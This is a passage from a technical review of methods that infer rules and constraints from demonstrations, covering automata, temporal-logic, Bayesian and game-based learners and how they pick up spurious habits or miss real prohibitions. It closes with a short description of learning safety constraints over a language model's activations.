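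The bound n on the number of states can determine which error the robot makes. Given *ab* and *aab*, a bound of five or more yields the automaton that accepts only those two traces, so a third wash is forbidden. With a bound of four, the algorithm can return "one or more washes, then an entry". With a bound of three, it can return the automaton that lets the robot enter unwashed, because no automaton with three or fewer states accepts both traces and a strict subset of what this one accepts. An engineer has to choose the bound without knowing how many states the true rule needs.

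Roy and colleagues tested their two formula learners on 12 common patterns, such as "never *a* after *b*". For each pattern, they generated 10,000 acceptable traces of ten events and allowed formulas of up to size ten. The faster learner returned a formula at least as strict as the true one in 5 of the 12 cases, and the slower one did so in 3. In the other cases, the learned formula allowed at least one trace that the true formula forbade.

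That is a poor result for a method that favours strictness, although the setup explains part of it. Each search had a limit of 1,000 seconds, and the faster learner compared formulas only over short traces, so it could not guarantee finding a strongest one. But even a strongest formula can be permissive in places, because it may forbid harmless things while allowing things the true rule forbids.

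They also applied the learners to 10,000 traces from a simulated drone, sorted into three groups. One learned formula meant that the drone either always glides or never glides. This may accurately describe the recorded flights, but as a constraint it would forbid a drone that had started under power from ever cutting its thrust to glide.

### The shortest description of rule and demonstrations

Instead of fixing a size limit, a learner can charge for every part of a rule and check whether the rule explains enough to be worth its cost. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, minimise

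U(φ) = size(φ) + θ × h(φ)

Here size(φ) is the length of the rule φ in a fixed code, and h(φ) is the "surprise" of the demonstrations, −ln P(demonstrations | φ). The surprise is high when an agent trying to satisfy φ would rarely behave as the expert did. The weight θ sets how much surprise counts relative to length.

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), by some of the same researchers, uses a simpler criterion, which favours the rule that demonstrations satisfy far more often than random actions would. If every demonstration complies and random actions comply with probability q, the rule scores ln(1/q). The formula "true" scores zero, while a rule that random actions satisfy once in a thousand runs scores 6.9. Among rules that all the demonstrations satisfy, the one that random actions are least likely to satisfy always scores highest. The criterion therefore favours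 spurious constraints unless something else limits the candidates, as the size term does in the 2021 method.

With that term, whether a prohibition is worth including depends on the number of demonstrations. Under Scobee and Sastry's probability model, a prohibition that 5 percent of unrestricted runs would break lowers the surprise of each compliant run by 0.051. If writing it down takes 10 units and θ is 1, it becomes worth including after 195 demonstrations, whereas their fixed threshold always excludes it. Joint description length therefore tends to miss constraints when there are few demonstrations. When there are many, it can pick up subtle prohibitions, but it can also mistake a habit for one.

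The search generates its own labelled examples. The program starts with a small automaton and uses a planner to predict how a fairly competent agent would act if that automaton defined its task. It then looks for a point where the expert did something the planner had rated unlikely. If the planner predicted a direct route and the expert took a detour, the program labels the direct route as a failure and looks for a small automaton that rejects it. It can also relabel a failure as a success. It usually keeps changes that lower U, but sometimes accepts a worse automaton to avoid getting stuck.

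Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested this on a simulated 8-by-8 grid where wind pushed the agent down with probability 1/32 at each step. The agent had to reach a recharging tile and avoid lava. If it got wet on a water tile, it also had to visit a drying tile before recharging. The agent went straight to the recharging tile in one demonstration, while in the other it slipped into water, visited a drying tile and then moved on.

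In one experiment, the learner was given the rules about lava and recharging in advance, along with an unfinished recording of the wet run. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. In the other experiment, it was given both complete runs but no prior information about the task. The score improved sharply at 15 iterations, when the search found that one type of tile causes permanent failure. Both searches recovered the ordering rule, and both found better automata than searches that enumerated automata by size or chose at random where to alter the expert's path.

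One or two demonstrations is very little data, but the setup made learning easier because the learner saw only tile colours, ignored blank tiles and treated repeated colours as one. Likewise treating repeated letters as one would turn *aab* into *ab*, so the learner could never infer a limit on washing, real or spurious.

The learned automata still differed from the true one, mostly in what they accepted after the agent visited one type of tile. Within the planner's 15-step horizon, the competing automata predicted nearly the same behaviour, and many had exactly the same score. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of demonstrations, because a learner needs strong prior assumptions or other information to distinguish two tasks that lead to very similar behaviour in a given environment.

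The encoding used to measure size is one such assumption. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022) repeated the grid experiment but described the task as several small automata that must all accept a run. The learned rule matched the true one exactly, whereas the single automaton from 2021 had allowed a visit that the true rule forbids. Splitting the task made separate requirements shorter to write down, which was enough here to recover the missing constraint. This is one task on one grid, and a single automaton might do better on a task that divides less neatly.

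### Rules that make the expert's choices optimal

The last approach assumes that the expert doesn't waste effort. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) gives the example of a robot that visits region 1 and then region 2, and otherwise keeps its path short. The formulas "true" and "visit either region" both accept this run. But if visiting either region were enough, the second visit would be wasted effort, so an efficient demonstrator must have been following a different rule.

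Their algorithm proposes a small formula that the demonstrations satisfy, then searches for a run that also satisfies it but scores better on the task's objective. If it finds one, the true rule must forbid that run, so the algorithm adds it as a negative example and tries again. When no formula of the current size fits, it allows a larger one. Under certain assumptions, including a planner that always finds a better-scoring run if one exists, the result is the shortest formula under which every demonstration is optimal.

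Real experts are not perfectly efficient, so the algorithm allows for some excess cost δ. It rejects a formula only if some run that satisfies it costs less than

cost of the demonstration / (1 + δ)

The porters take five minutes by the east corridor, although the theatres would take four. With δ at zero, the rule "true" fails because it permits the four-minute route. "Never enter the theatres" passes because no remaining route takes less than five minutes. A learner that considers only bans stops there, with one correct ban and no spurious ones. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm banned the west corridor and the basement on the same evidence, and both methods miss the ban on the isolation ward.

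But a temporal-logic learner can also infer rules that require visits. "Eventually visit the east corridor" rules out the theatre route too, and makes five minutes the shortest allowed time. It would also wrongly forbid every trip through the west corridor. Depending on the operators available, this rule can be as short as the ban on the theatres. In that case, neither travel time nor rule length would distinguish the right rule from the wrong one.

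The result also depends on δ. At 0.25 or more, the four-minute route is no longer fast enough to count as evidence, so the algorithm accepts "true" and loses the theatre ban. If δ is too low, a clumsy detour looks like an attempt to avoid something forbidden, and the algorithm can infer a prohibition that doesn't exist. In a longer journal version, *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou and colleagues suggest estimating δ from repeated attempts at the same task. They add a margin because an underestimate can exclude the true formula, although the margin makes the algorithm more likely to miss constraints.

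In one test of the 2020 method, a simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From one demonstration on one floor plan, the algorithm learned to avoid both obstacles, reach the coffee machine and the goal, and visit the mug before the coffee machine. It did not learn that the coffee machine must come before the goal. Adding this rule did not make the best possible run on that floor plan any worse, so the demonstration was optimal with or without it.

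Adding a demonstration from another floor plan solved the problem. There, the robot doubled back to the coffee machine before going to the goal, although visiting the goal first would have been shorter. The algorithm first proposed visiting all three places in any order, found a shorter run that did so, and then returned the full correct formula. The extra demonstration helped because obeying the missing rule required a longer route on the new floor plan. Another run on the original floor plan would not have helped, though a teacher could have settled the question with one answer.

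A single demonstration misled the algorithm in a simulated task where a drone had to visit three regions around a building without hitting the building. The algorithm swapped the building with one of the regions, so its formula, read with the intended labels, required the drone to enter the building and forbade it from visiting that region. With two or more demonstrations, the algorithm recovered the correct formula, and with all four it also recovered the exact boundaries of the regions and the weights in the cost function.

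The method also handled human demonstrations with a large allowance for inefficiency. Chou and colleagues recorded two demonstrations in virtual reality of a seven-jointed robot arm preparing a drink. The arm had to press a tap button, grasp a cup and deliver it to a customer, and hold it in a suitable pose from the moment of grasping. They set δ to 0.7, so a competing run had to cost less than about 59 percent of the demonstration to count as evidence. The algorithm went through three formulas, each stricter than the one before:

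| Candidate | Button before cup? | Pose rule applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not required | reaching the customer |
| 2 | not required | grasping the cup |
| 3 (correct) | required | grasping the cup |

Both demonstrations also passed through an irrelevant region where the robot could have handed over the cup. The final formula left this region out, partly because passing through it added no cost and partly because the search favors short formulas. A search for the strongest formula that the demonstrations satisfy with a margin could have produced a rule requiring the visit, since both included it.

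The journal version describes how an engineer can steer the search towards either error by weighting the logical operators. The algorithm can try restrictive formulas first, which usually takes fewer rounds because they permit fewer efficient alternatives. Or it can try loose formulas first, which takes longer but produces a list of formulas that the demonstrator's behaviour rules out. If several formulas explain the demonstrations equally well, the order can determine which one the robot follows.

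## How does a demonstrator's habit become a rule?

People do many things the same way every time even though nothing requires them to. Recordings show the regularity but not the reason for it, so a learner that favours strict rules can easily infer that departing from a habit is forbidden. This happened in a study of people laying a dinner table, where the learned rule included a cutlery requirement that nobody had imposed.

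### Laying the table 71 times

Shah, Kamath and colleagues first reported the study in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018). Their longer version, *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (2023), adds detail and a second application. Six people set the table a total of 71 times while a motion-capture system tracked their wrists and eight pieces: a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. The menu determined which pieces belonged on the table.

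The researchers defined the true rule in advance. Demonstrators had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece and place every item the menu called for. They also had to put down the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order, because the three form a stack. The rule did not otherwise restrict the order.

The learner could build its formula from only three kinds of clause, joined by "and":

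| Clause | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always | always *p* | wrists always clear of the centrepiece |
| Eventually | if *a* is needed, eventually *a* | if the menu needs a spoon, someone places it |
| In this order | if *a* is needed, not *b* until *a* | if the menu needs a fork, no spoon until the fork is down |

The true rule has 12 clauses in this form: one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the stack, because "dinner plate before bowl" counts as a separate clause.

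The learner also needs a prior, which is the probability it gives each formula before any demonstration. Shah and colleagues tried three priors, which all include each possible "always" and "eventually" clause with probability 0.8 but arrange the order clauses differently. The single-chain prior puts everything in one fixed sequence. It can't express the table rule, which leaves the order of most pairs free, so they used it only in a simulation. The chains prior allows several separate sequences, with no required order between them. The forest prior allows branching, so one piece may have to precede several others that can come in any order.

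Their likelihood treats each clause as independent and equally likely to be true or false. A formula with N clauses has 2ᴺ combinations of true and false, only one of which satisfies it. A demonstration that complies gets a score of 2ᴺ, so each extra clause doubles the probability assigned to it. Unlike the likelihood Scobee and Sastry use for forbidden states, this one doesn't model how people move or what they want.

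A coin toss is a reasonable model for one pair of pieces that people place in random order, but a poor one for long sequences, because the pairs in a sequence aren't independent. Fixing the order of all eight pieces takes 28 clauses, which multiply the score by about 268 million for each compliant demonstration. Eight pieces have only 40,320 possible orders, so the likelihood would overstate the evidence for that sequence by a factor of about 6,700 per demonstration.

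### How 67 demonstrations outweighed four

With the forest prior and all 71 demonstrations, the top-ranked formula had one extra order clause. It required the fork to come before the spoon, although four of the demonstrations broke that order.

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would have discarded this rule at the first exception. Shah and colleagues' learner tolerates exceptions, so that one slip doesn't erase a real rule. A demonstration that breaks a formula gets a small fixed score instead of zero, and their published setting puts it at about 103 for this task. The two formulas then compare as follows:

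| | True rule (12 clauses) | With fork before spoon (13 clauses) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 67 compliant demonstrations | 4,096 | 8,192 | 2 to 1 for the extra clause |
| Each of the 4 exceptions | 4,096 | 103 | 40 to 1 against it |

Each of the 67 compliant demonstrations doubles the odds in favour of the extra clause, which multiplies them by about 1.5 × 10²⁰ in total. The four exceptions each count 40 to 1 against the clause, a combined factor of only about 2.5 million. The demonstrations therefore favour the clause by a factor of about 6 × 10¹³. The forest prior, with its published settings, makes the longer formula ten times less probable at the start, which hardly affects the result. Each exception would have had to count about 110,000 to 1 against the clause to cancel the 67 compliant demonstrations.

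This calculation uses the published constant as a score. Shah and colleagues say they chose it so that one non-compliant demonstration would cancel four compliant ones, and at 40 to 1 it cancels about five. If the constant were a penalty on the logarithm of the score, one non-compliant demonstration would outweigh all 67 compliant ones, and the fork clause should not have ranked first.

On the same reading, any ordering that people follow more than about 84 percent of the time will eventually become part of the rule. More demonstrations at the same rate only increase the advantage of including it. A harsher penalty would raise that threshold, but it would also make the learner quicker to drop a real rule that people occasionally break.

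The effect of changing the prior is less certain. The 2018 paper reports that the chains prior identified the true rule in all cases, but the 2023 version says only that the true rule was among the five highest-ranked formulas, so a wrong formula may have ranked above it. Both priors use the same likelihood, so the fork clause should score well under either. In a simulated task with no required order, the forest prior also produced more extra order clauses than the chains prior. Shah and colleagues link this to the forest prior's tendency to return longer chains, which may also have contributed to the result in the dinner-table task.

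The method can also omit a real constraint. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, used the formulas learned from 30 of the demonstrations to plan a robot's actions. The true rule ranked fourth of the 25 formulas, and the top formula lacked an order requirement that the true rule contained. If all 30 demonstrations had kept that order, adding the requirement would have multiplied the formula's score by about a billion. So either some demonstrations broke the order, or the learner, which samples formulas at random, had not found the higher-scoring formula.

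Removing the reward for extra clauses can make the learned formulas overly permissive. Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that gives every satisfied formula the same score, however many clauses it has. In a simulated task with a fixed visiting order, it favoured simple formulas that captured little of the task, so they kept the likelihood that rewards strictness.

Extra order clauses are fairly harmless while every piece is available, because a robot that obeys them still sets the table correctly. The real stacking rule leaves 6,720 possible orders for the eight pieces, and an extra clause requiring the fork before the spoon halves that to 3,360. But if the fork is still in the dishwasher, a robot that obeys the extra clause can't place the spoon either.

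The 2023 version describes a more serious example from simulated air-combat exercises. An expert judged whether each of 24 missions had met its objectives, so here the learner had both failures and successes to learn from. For the objective of losing no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft, it learned a formula that also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the enemy to lose 75 percent of its fighters. Neither was part of the objective, but both often accompanied success. Under this formula, a mission that turned back early without losing any aircraft would count as a failure.

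### Coincidence fades faster than habit

Fork before spoon is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because people put the fork down first in 67 of 71 demonstrations, or 94 percent. At that rate, a run of several demonstrations without an exception is likely. If people instead placed the eight pieces in a random order each time, any given pair of the 28 would keep the same order through n demonstrations with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

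| Demonstrations | Pairs in a constant order by chance | Probability that the 94 percent habit has no exception |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 89% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 56% |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 31% |
| 50 | practically zero | 6% |

After five demonstrations, a learner that treats every unbroken order as a rule would pick up, on average, one or two spurious rules by chance. After ten, it would pick up almost none that way, but the fork habit would still be more likely than not to look like a strict rule. That probability would fall to half after about 12 demonstrations and to 10 percent after about 40.

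In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, simulated agents with no habits visited five points that could be visited in any order. With ten or more demonstrations, both the chains prior and the forest prior ranked the correct formula first. In the dinner-table task, the forest prior did not rank the correct formula first even with 71 demonstrations.

The 94 percent figure is a rough measure of the habit. An order clause holds automatically when the menu leaves out the fork or the spoon, so some of the 67 compliant demonstrations may not have involved any choice of order. The average can also hide differences between people. If one left-handed participant had produced all four exceptions, the other five would have kept the order every time, and more recordings of those five would never have shown that it was optional.

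The number of people can therefore matter more than the number of recordings. If one person always lays eight items on the table in the same sequence, all 28 pairs of items keep their order, whether the learner has ten recordings or a thousand. If six people each stick to a sequence they settled on at random, on average fewer than one pair (28/32, or 0.875) will have the same order for all six. Real people don't choose their habits at random, though. They share right-handedness, kitchen layouts and the way their parents did it, so even a large and varied group will have some habits in common.

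### Preferences that the reward leaves out

A habit often has a reason, such as comfort or effort, that the learner's reward doesn't include. Anwar and colleagues argue that the main task is often easy to write as a simple reward, which leaves the learner to work out only what not to do. But people care about more than the main task. A porter might avoid a corridor because it slopes, while the reward counts only minutes. The learner can change only the constraint, so it has to use the constraint to explain the avoidance.

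Suppose the theatres are closed and a porter chooses between the east and west corridors, which both take five minutes. The west corridor has a slope, and pushing a trolley up it feels to the porter like two extra minutes. Under Scobee and Sastry's model of choice, the porter takes the west corridor about 12 percent of the time. The learner's model leaves out the slope, so it predicts 50 percent.

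The porter will then take the east corridor ten times in a row with probability 28 percent. The learner's model gives this a probability of 0.1 percent if the west corridor is allowed, so ten such trips are about a thousand times more likely under the model with a ban than without one. If the slope feels like four extra minutes, a porter who still considers the west corridor allowed will avoid it on ten trips in a row 83 percent of the time, and on a hundred in a row 16 percent of the time.

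Soft constraints can preserve how strong a demonstrator's preference is. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* defines its learned penalty as the assumed reward minus the reward that best explains the behaviour. The penalty therefore includes everything the engineer forgot, including both legal requirements and the effects of a demonstrator's sore back. But if the demonstrator would spend only two extra minutes to avoid a route, the penalty for that route can be small enough that the robot still takes it when the east corridor is blocked, whereas a hard constraint would stop the robot.

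The same paper criticises an earlier method by Wu and Lin (2018), which adjusts the reward according to how often demonstrators take each action. That method makes no attempt to keep the set of constraints small, so the paper predicts that it will find many spurious ones. The paper's own method looks for a minimal set, but that set can still include a strong, consistent preference, because such a preference explains a lot of behaviour.

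Another approach is to treat the reward as uncertain. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) describes a method for finding constraints under which each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the path would improve it. The learner doesn't need to know exactly what the demonstrator was minimising. This can help with the sloping corridor if effort is among the costs the learner considers. If it isn't, the learner has to attribute the influence of effort to something else, such as a constraint.

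A more direct way to account for effort is to learn the reward from recordings made before the constraint existed, as Scobee and Sastry did with people crossing an empty floor. The porter's dislike of the slope then becomes part of the reward. A hospital can do this for a new ban, but it probably has no recordings from before an old one.

Even a complete list of costs does not show how people turn preferences into actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this relationship is much more complex than any of the standard models, including the exponential one used here. They analyse how far a demonstrator can depart from each model before the learner draws wrong conclusions about the reward. In constraint inference, the reward is fixed, so this kind of error can end up in the constraint instead.

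### Limits of the equipment

Sometimes a demonstrator would have preferred to act differently but couldn't. In *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human* (October 2025), Li, Jain and colleagues studied people who controlled a robot arm with a joystick that moved only one axis at a time. The recorded movements were slow and broken into segments, although the arm could move along all its axes at once. A policy trained to copy the recordings took 100 seconds to pick up an object, compared with 12 seconds for the researchers' own method.

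One paper's simplest test was a grid with the start in the top-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. The demonstrator could move only up, down, left and right, and always went along the top row and down the last column. The learner could also move diagonally. Of the seven methods compared, only the paper's own method found the diagonal shortcut, while the others stayed on the demonstrated path.

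Li and colleagues build on an earlier method that trains a network to score states higher the closer they are to the goal. That method pushes the score towards zero for states that only the robot has visited, so a shortcut looks worthless if no human took it. Li and colleagues instead look for places where the robot's own run leaves familiar states and later returns to them. They give the states in between values that rise smoothly from one familiar state to the next.

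They also tested a simulated maze where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the robot's full acceleration. Their method reached the goal in every trial. The three imitation methods they compared it with succeeded in 69, 51 and 12 percent of trials.

These experiments concern rewards and imitation, so they don't measure how often a constraint learner turns a joystick's limits into a rule. But the risk follows from the method. A nominal model that allows diagonal moves will predict them in nearly every run across the grid, so their complete absence becomes very strong evidence for a ban. Scobee and Sastry's car example contains such a rule, an acceleration limit of 4 m/s² that the recorded car never exceeds because its engine can't. The same rule would be spurious for a car with a stronger engine.

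An engineer who knows about the joystick can simply give the nominal model the same one-axis limit. The model then predicts no diagonal moves, so their absence from the demonstrations is not evidence of a constraint. Li and colleagues note, however, that the demonstrator's limits may be unknown.

Assuming that the equipment explains everything is also risky. Someone who kept to the top row and last column of the grid might have had a poor joystick or might have been avoiding a forbidden area in the middle, and the recorded path would be the same. Li and colleagues' reward measures only progress towards the goal, so their method would take the diagonal in both cases. The method also needs a clear goal state, which a rule about how to behave along the way doesn't provide.

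### When the regularity really is a rule

Shah, Li and Shah use the example of setting a dinner table to argue that a learner shouldn't dismiss regularities too quickly. If a teacher always places the dishes before the cutlery, this could be a coincidence or a social convention, and they want the learner to keep both possibilities open while it plans. Many real rules are unstated conventions. A learner that treated every unexplained regularity as a habit would miss them, and missing one could do far more harm in a hospital than at a dinner table.

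In the study, the rule "fork before spoon" counts as an error partly because the researchers had decided what the true rule was. But they had also accepted all 71 demonstrations as correct, including the four that broke this order. If those judgments were right, the order was optional. An exception that everyone accepts is the clearest evidence against a strict rule, while an exception that the demonstrator immediately corrects is evidence for one.

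If the demonstrator never breaks the order, the most useful evidence comes from situations where keeping it is inconvenient. Suppose people keep a convention 99 percent of the time, however inconvenient it is. They keep a habit 94 percent of the time when the fork is within reach, but only 30 percent of the time when they have to fetch it from another room. An ordinary demonstration with the fork placed first then favours the convention by only 0.99 to 0.94, or about 1.05 to 1. If the demonstrator has to fetch the fork and still places it first, the ratio is 3.3 to 1. Three such demonstrations provide about as much evidence as 69 ordinary ones.

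Those percentages are invented, and a demonstrator may also drop a mild convention when it becomes inconvenient. But the comparison explains why repeating the same easy task is such a slow way to find out. In the 2023 version, Shah and colleagues mention an extension of their method by Sobti, Shome and Kavraki that deliberately changes the demonstrator's surroundings to get more varied and informative demonstrations.

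Other changes test particular explanations. If the pattern disappears when the same person switches from a joystick to guiding the arm by hand, the joystick was probably responsible. If it disappears when someone else does the job, it was probably a personal habit. A pattern that survives both changes could still be a shared preference, such as avoiding a slope that everybody dislikes. Asking the demonstrators may then be easier than recording them again, but they may disagree. Shah, Li and Shah point out that two culinary experts can hold strong but different opinions about the same table, in which case there is no single convention for the learner to recover.

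## When does a gap in the data become a prohibition?

The recordings can lack visits to a place even when porters have no habit of avoiding it. For example, no porter had an errand in the hospital's basement store during the month of recording. Whether the robot treats the basement as closed depends on how varied the recorded errands were and how the learning algorithm handles places that none of them reached.

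### How many harmless places stay empty

Suppose a floor has 100 harmless cells, and each demonstrated trip crosses any given cell with probability 5 percent. If the trips are independent, the probability that n trips all miss a given cell is 0.95ⁿ. On average, 20 trips therefore leave about 36 cells unvisited, and 100 trips leave fewer than one.

These figures apply when the trips are varied and every cell is equally busy. The table shows how many cells stay empty when either condition fails.

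| Demonstrations | Every cell 5% | Half the cells 9%, half 1% | Five porters, each repeating one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 | 48 | 77 |
| 50 | 8 | 31 | 77 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 18 | 77 |
| 200 | practically zero | 7 | 77 |

When traffic is uneven, demonstrations quickly cover the busy cells but rarely reach the quiet ones. Bringing the expected number of empty cells below one then takes about 390 demonstrations, even though the average traffic per cell is unchanged. Five porters who never change their routes provide only five independent trips, however long the recording runs.

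When no demonstration enters a cell, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, at its usual threshold, bans the cell only if earlier bans have raised the predicted traffic through it. Even so, it banned three free squares in the obstacle study. Learners that use neural networks often have no such threshold.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues describe constraint inference as a game between two programs. The policy player looks for the policy π that earns the most reward while scoring no worse than the expert under the current constraint. The constraint player then searches a class of candidate constraints for the one that best separates the learner from the expert, which means maximising

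J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

Here π_E is the expert's policy and J(π, c) is the total cost of π under constraint c. The two players take turns. In each round the constraint player considers all the policies so far, and a small extra term keeps its choice from changing too sharply between rounds. If the policy player finds a shortcut through the theatres that earns more reward but that no porter takes, the constraint player can gain by making the theatres costly, and the policy player then has to find another route.

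Kim and colleagues prove that at least one constraint from these rounds leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert, and whose true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. This result covers the robot's behaviour on the demonstrated task, but guarantees little about the rest of the constraint. A constraint that also forbids entering the basement can meet the guarantee just as easily, because the robot can match the porters without going downstairs.

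The constraint player even has a reason to close it. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s during a run. The quantity that the constraint player maximises is then

Σ (ρ_learner(s, a) − ρ_expert(s, a)) × c(s, a)

Suppose the learner enters the basement an average of 0.03 times per run and the porters never do. Raising the basement's cost from 0 to 1 adds 0.03 to the sum, and no other term penalizes this mistaken increase.

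Reinforcement learners commonly receive a bonus for acting unpredictably, which stops them from settling too early on a poor policy. With this bonus, the learner has a nonzero probability of reaching each accessible place. The constraint player gains by forbidding any of these places that the expert skipped, so its best move is to forbid them all. Kim and colleagues identify this as a weakness of learning from a single task and warn that the resulting rule will transfer badly to a new task.

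In their software, the size of the gain hardly matters. They train the constraint network to output 1 on the learner's states and −1 on the expert's, though its outputs are limited to the range from 0 to 1. If only the learner visited a state, every training label there is 1, so a sufficiently flexible network will learn to forbid that state whether the learner visited it once or a thousand times.

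A less flexible constraint can't forbid just one patch that the demonstrations never visited. Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, with 20 demonstrated runs for each experiment. One true rule capped the ant's speed at 0.75, and another kept it on one side of a straight line. The learner could use only a linear function of speed in the first case and of position in the second. After ten rounds, the learned rules were off by 0.006 for speed and 0.000 for position, averaged over three repetitions. Their adaptation of Chou, Berenson and Ozay's method was off by 0.246 and 0.311. But someone had to specify that the rule was a speed limit or a straight line, and a single straight line rarely separates a building's closed areas from its open ones.

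### Pooling several tasks

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to learn one constraint from many tasks. Each task has its own reward, but the true constraint and the way the robot moves are the same in all of them. The policy player trains a separate policy for each task. The constraint player must find a single constraint to use against all of these policies, and it may not choose one that any expert violates. If an expert went to the basement store in just one task, the learned constraint could not make the basement off-limits in any task.

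This was tested with a simulated ant in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. The ant started at the top left or bottom left and had to reach one of ten goals in the rightmost column. It could pass through walls, but each step inside one carried a penalty that was hidden from the learner. A network trained on demonstrations for one goal learned walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. A network trained on demonstrations for all ten goals recovered roughly the real maze, and the policies matched the experts' reward and violations after one round.

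Kim and colleagues also trained ten separate networks, one per goal, and took either the average or the maximum of their outputs, but both methods produced poor maps. The maximum forbids a cell if any one network does, so it includes the false constraints from all ten. Averaging has a similar problem, because if a corridor leads to only one goal, the other nine networks may forbid it. In the pooled training, one expert's walk through that corridor is evidence that it is allowed for every goal.

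This is good evidence that demonstrations with varied goals remove spurious constraints, since the maze stayed the same and only the goals changed. It is weaker evidence about new goals, because the reported policies pursued the same ten goals as the demonstrations.

### How many tasks are enough?

Kim and colleagues give conditions under which the demonstrations determine the constraint exactly, apart from its scale. The demonstrations must come from as many expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and no policy may be a mixture of the others. Each expert must also be optimal under the constraint and able to earn more reward by breaking it. A hospital with 200 squares and four moves on each would require 800 expert policies.

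A policy can be written as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, which makes it a point in 800 dimensions. The constraint is a flat boundary between safe and unsafe points, and fixing its position takes 800 independent points that lie on it. If the constraint doesn't limit an expert's behavior, the expert's policy lies inside the safe region and reveals little about where the boundary is.

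The result also suits a cap on average noise much better than a ban on entering the theatres. It assumes that every expert's policy lies in the interior of the set of possible policies, which requires each expert to take every available action at least occasionally. A porter who never enters the theatres doesn't meet that condition.

Kim and colleagues call exact recovery too strong a goal, since a robot needs the rule only where its errands tempt it to go. Their weaker condition assumes that tasks arrive at random from a fixed distribution. The number of tasks the learner needs then grows as

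log(|F| / δ) × (2T)² / ε²

where |F| is the number of candidate constraints, δ is the accepted chance of failure, T is the length of a run and ε is the accepted error. With enough tasks and rounds, the learned constraint leads to policies that are nearly as safe and nearly as rewarding as the experts', on average over new tasks.

The more candidate rules a learner can choose from, the more demonstrations it needs to rule out the spurious ones. Suppose a spurious rule would forbid what the expert does on more than 5 percent of errands. Each random errand then has a more than 5 percent chance of exposing the rule, so the chance that K errands all fail to expose it is below 0.95ᴷ. If the learner chooses from a library of 1,000 candidate rules, 194 errands bring the chance that any rule this bad goes unexposed below 5 percent. If the learner may forbid any combination of 200 squares, it needs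 about 2,760 errands for the same assurance.

The assurance also holds only on average. If one errand in a thousand goes to the basement, a spurious ban on the basement barely changes that average, even though the robot fails completely on that errand.

### Allowing only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from the cautious assumption. Its method allows a policy only if safe demonstrations show it to be safe. This caution means the method doesn't need to know what reward the demonstrators were pursuing.

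The method describes each policy π by a list of features f(π), such as the expected minutes of noise on the wards. It assumes that the true cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights φ and an unknown limit ξ. If k demonstrated policies all stay within the limit, so does any mixture of them:

φ · (λ₁f(π₁) + … + λₖf(πₖ)) ≤ ξ

The inequality holds because the shares λ are nonnegative and add up to one, and a weighted average of numbers below ξ is also below ξ. The safe set contains every policy whose features match such a mixture. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe, since for any policy outside the safe set, some constraint allows all the demonstrations but forbids that policy.

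Suppose one porter makes noise on the wards for 10 minutes and spends no time in crowded halls, while another makes no noise and spends 10 minutes in the halls. The learner allows the robot to do five minutes of each, although neither porter did. But it has no information that less of either is safer, so it adds a spurious constraint that forbids four minutes of each.

Kim and colleagues object that this forces the learner to replay what experts did, so it can't generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. Their criticism is strongest when every state and action has its own feature, because mixing demonstrations then amounts to replaying them. With only a few features, a route that no porter ever walked can qualify if its feature totals match those of a mix of demonstrations.

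Using fewer features also has a risk. Lindner and colleagues limited the features in their driving simulation to four relevant to safety. Using all of them would have required more demonstrations, and more varied ones, for the learner to find that the others were harmless. Choosing only four assumes this in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if an engineer leaves out a feature that matters.

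Even so, their program needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve high returns. With fewer, it relied on a fallback controller that kept the car still and earned no reward. But this caution keeps the learner from breaking prohibitions that never affected the experts. If time in the isolation ward is one of the features and no porter ever went there, the robot stays out. Neither Scobee and Sastry's search nor Kim and colleagues' game offers that protection unless the learner happens to enter the ward.

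### A safe region inside a language model

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) applies the same geometry to text. A language model turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces each word. Chen and colleagues draw a polytope, a region with flat sides, around the activations that accompany acceptable text, and each side acts as one constraint.

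Chen and colleagues could not treat all mixtures of safe examples as safe, because two of their three models have activations with 4,096 dimensions, and the method Lindner and colleagues used to calculate the safe set becomes impractical at that size. Chen and colleagues instead train a classifier on text labelled safe or unsafe. This changes how gaps are filled, because the boundary now depends on examples of both kinds, and text unlike any of the examples can fall on either side.

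The labels are also coarse. To train the defence, Chen and colleagues collected responses to three types of attacks meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. They labelled the activations for every word in a harmful response as unsafe, including words that would be harmless elsewhere.

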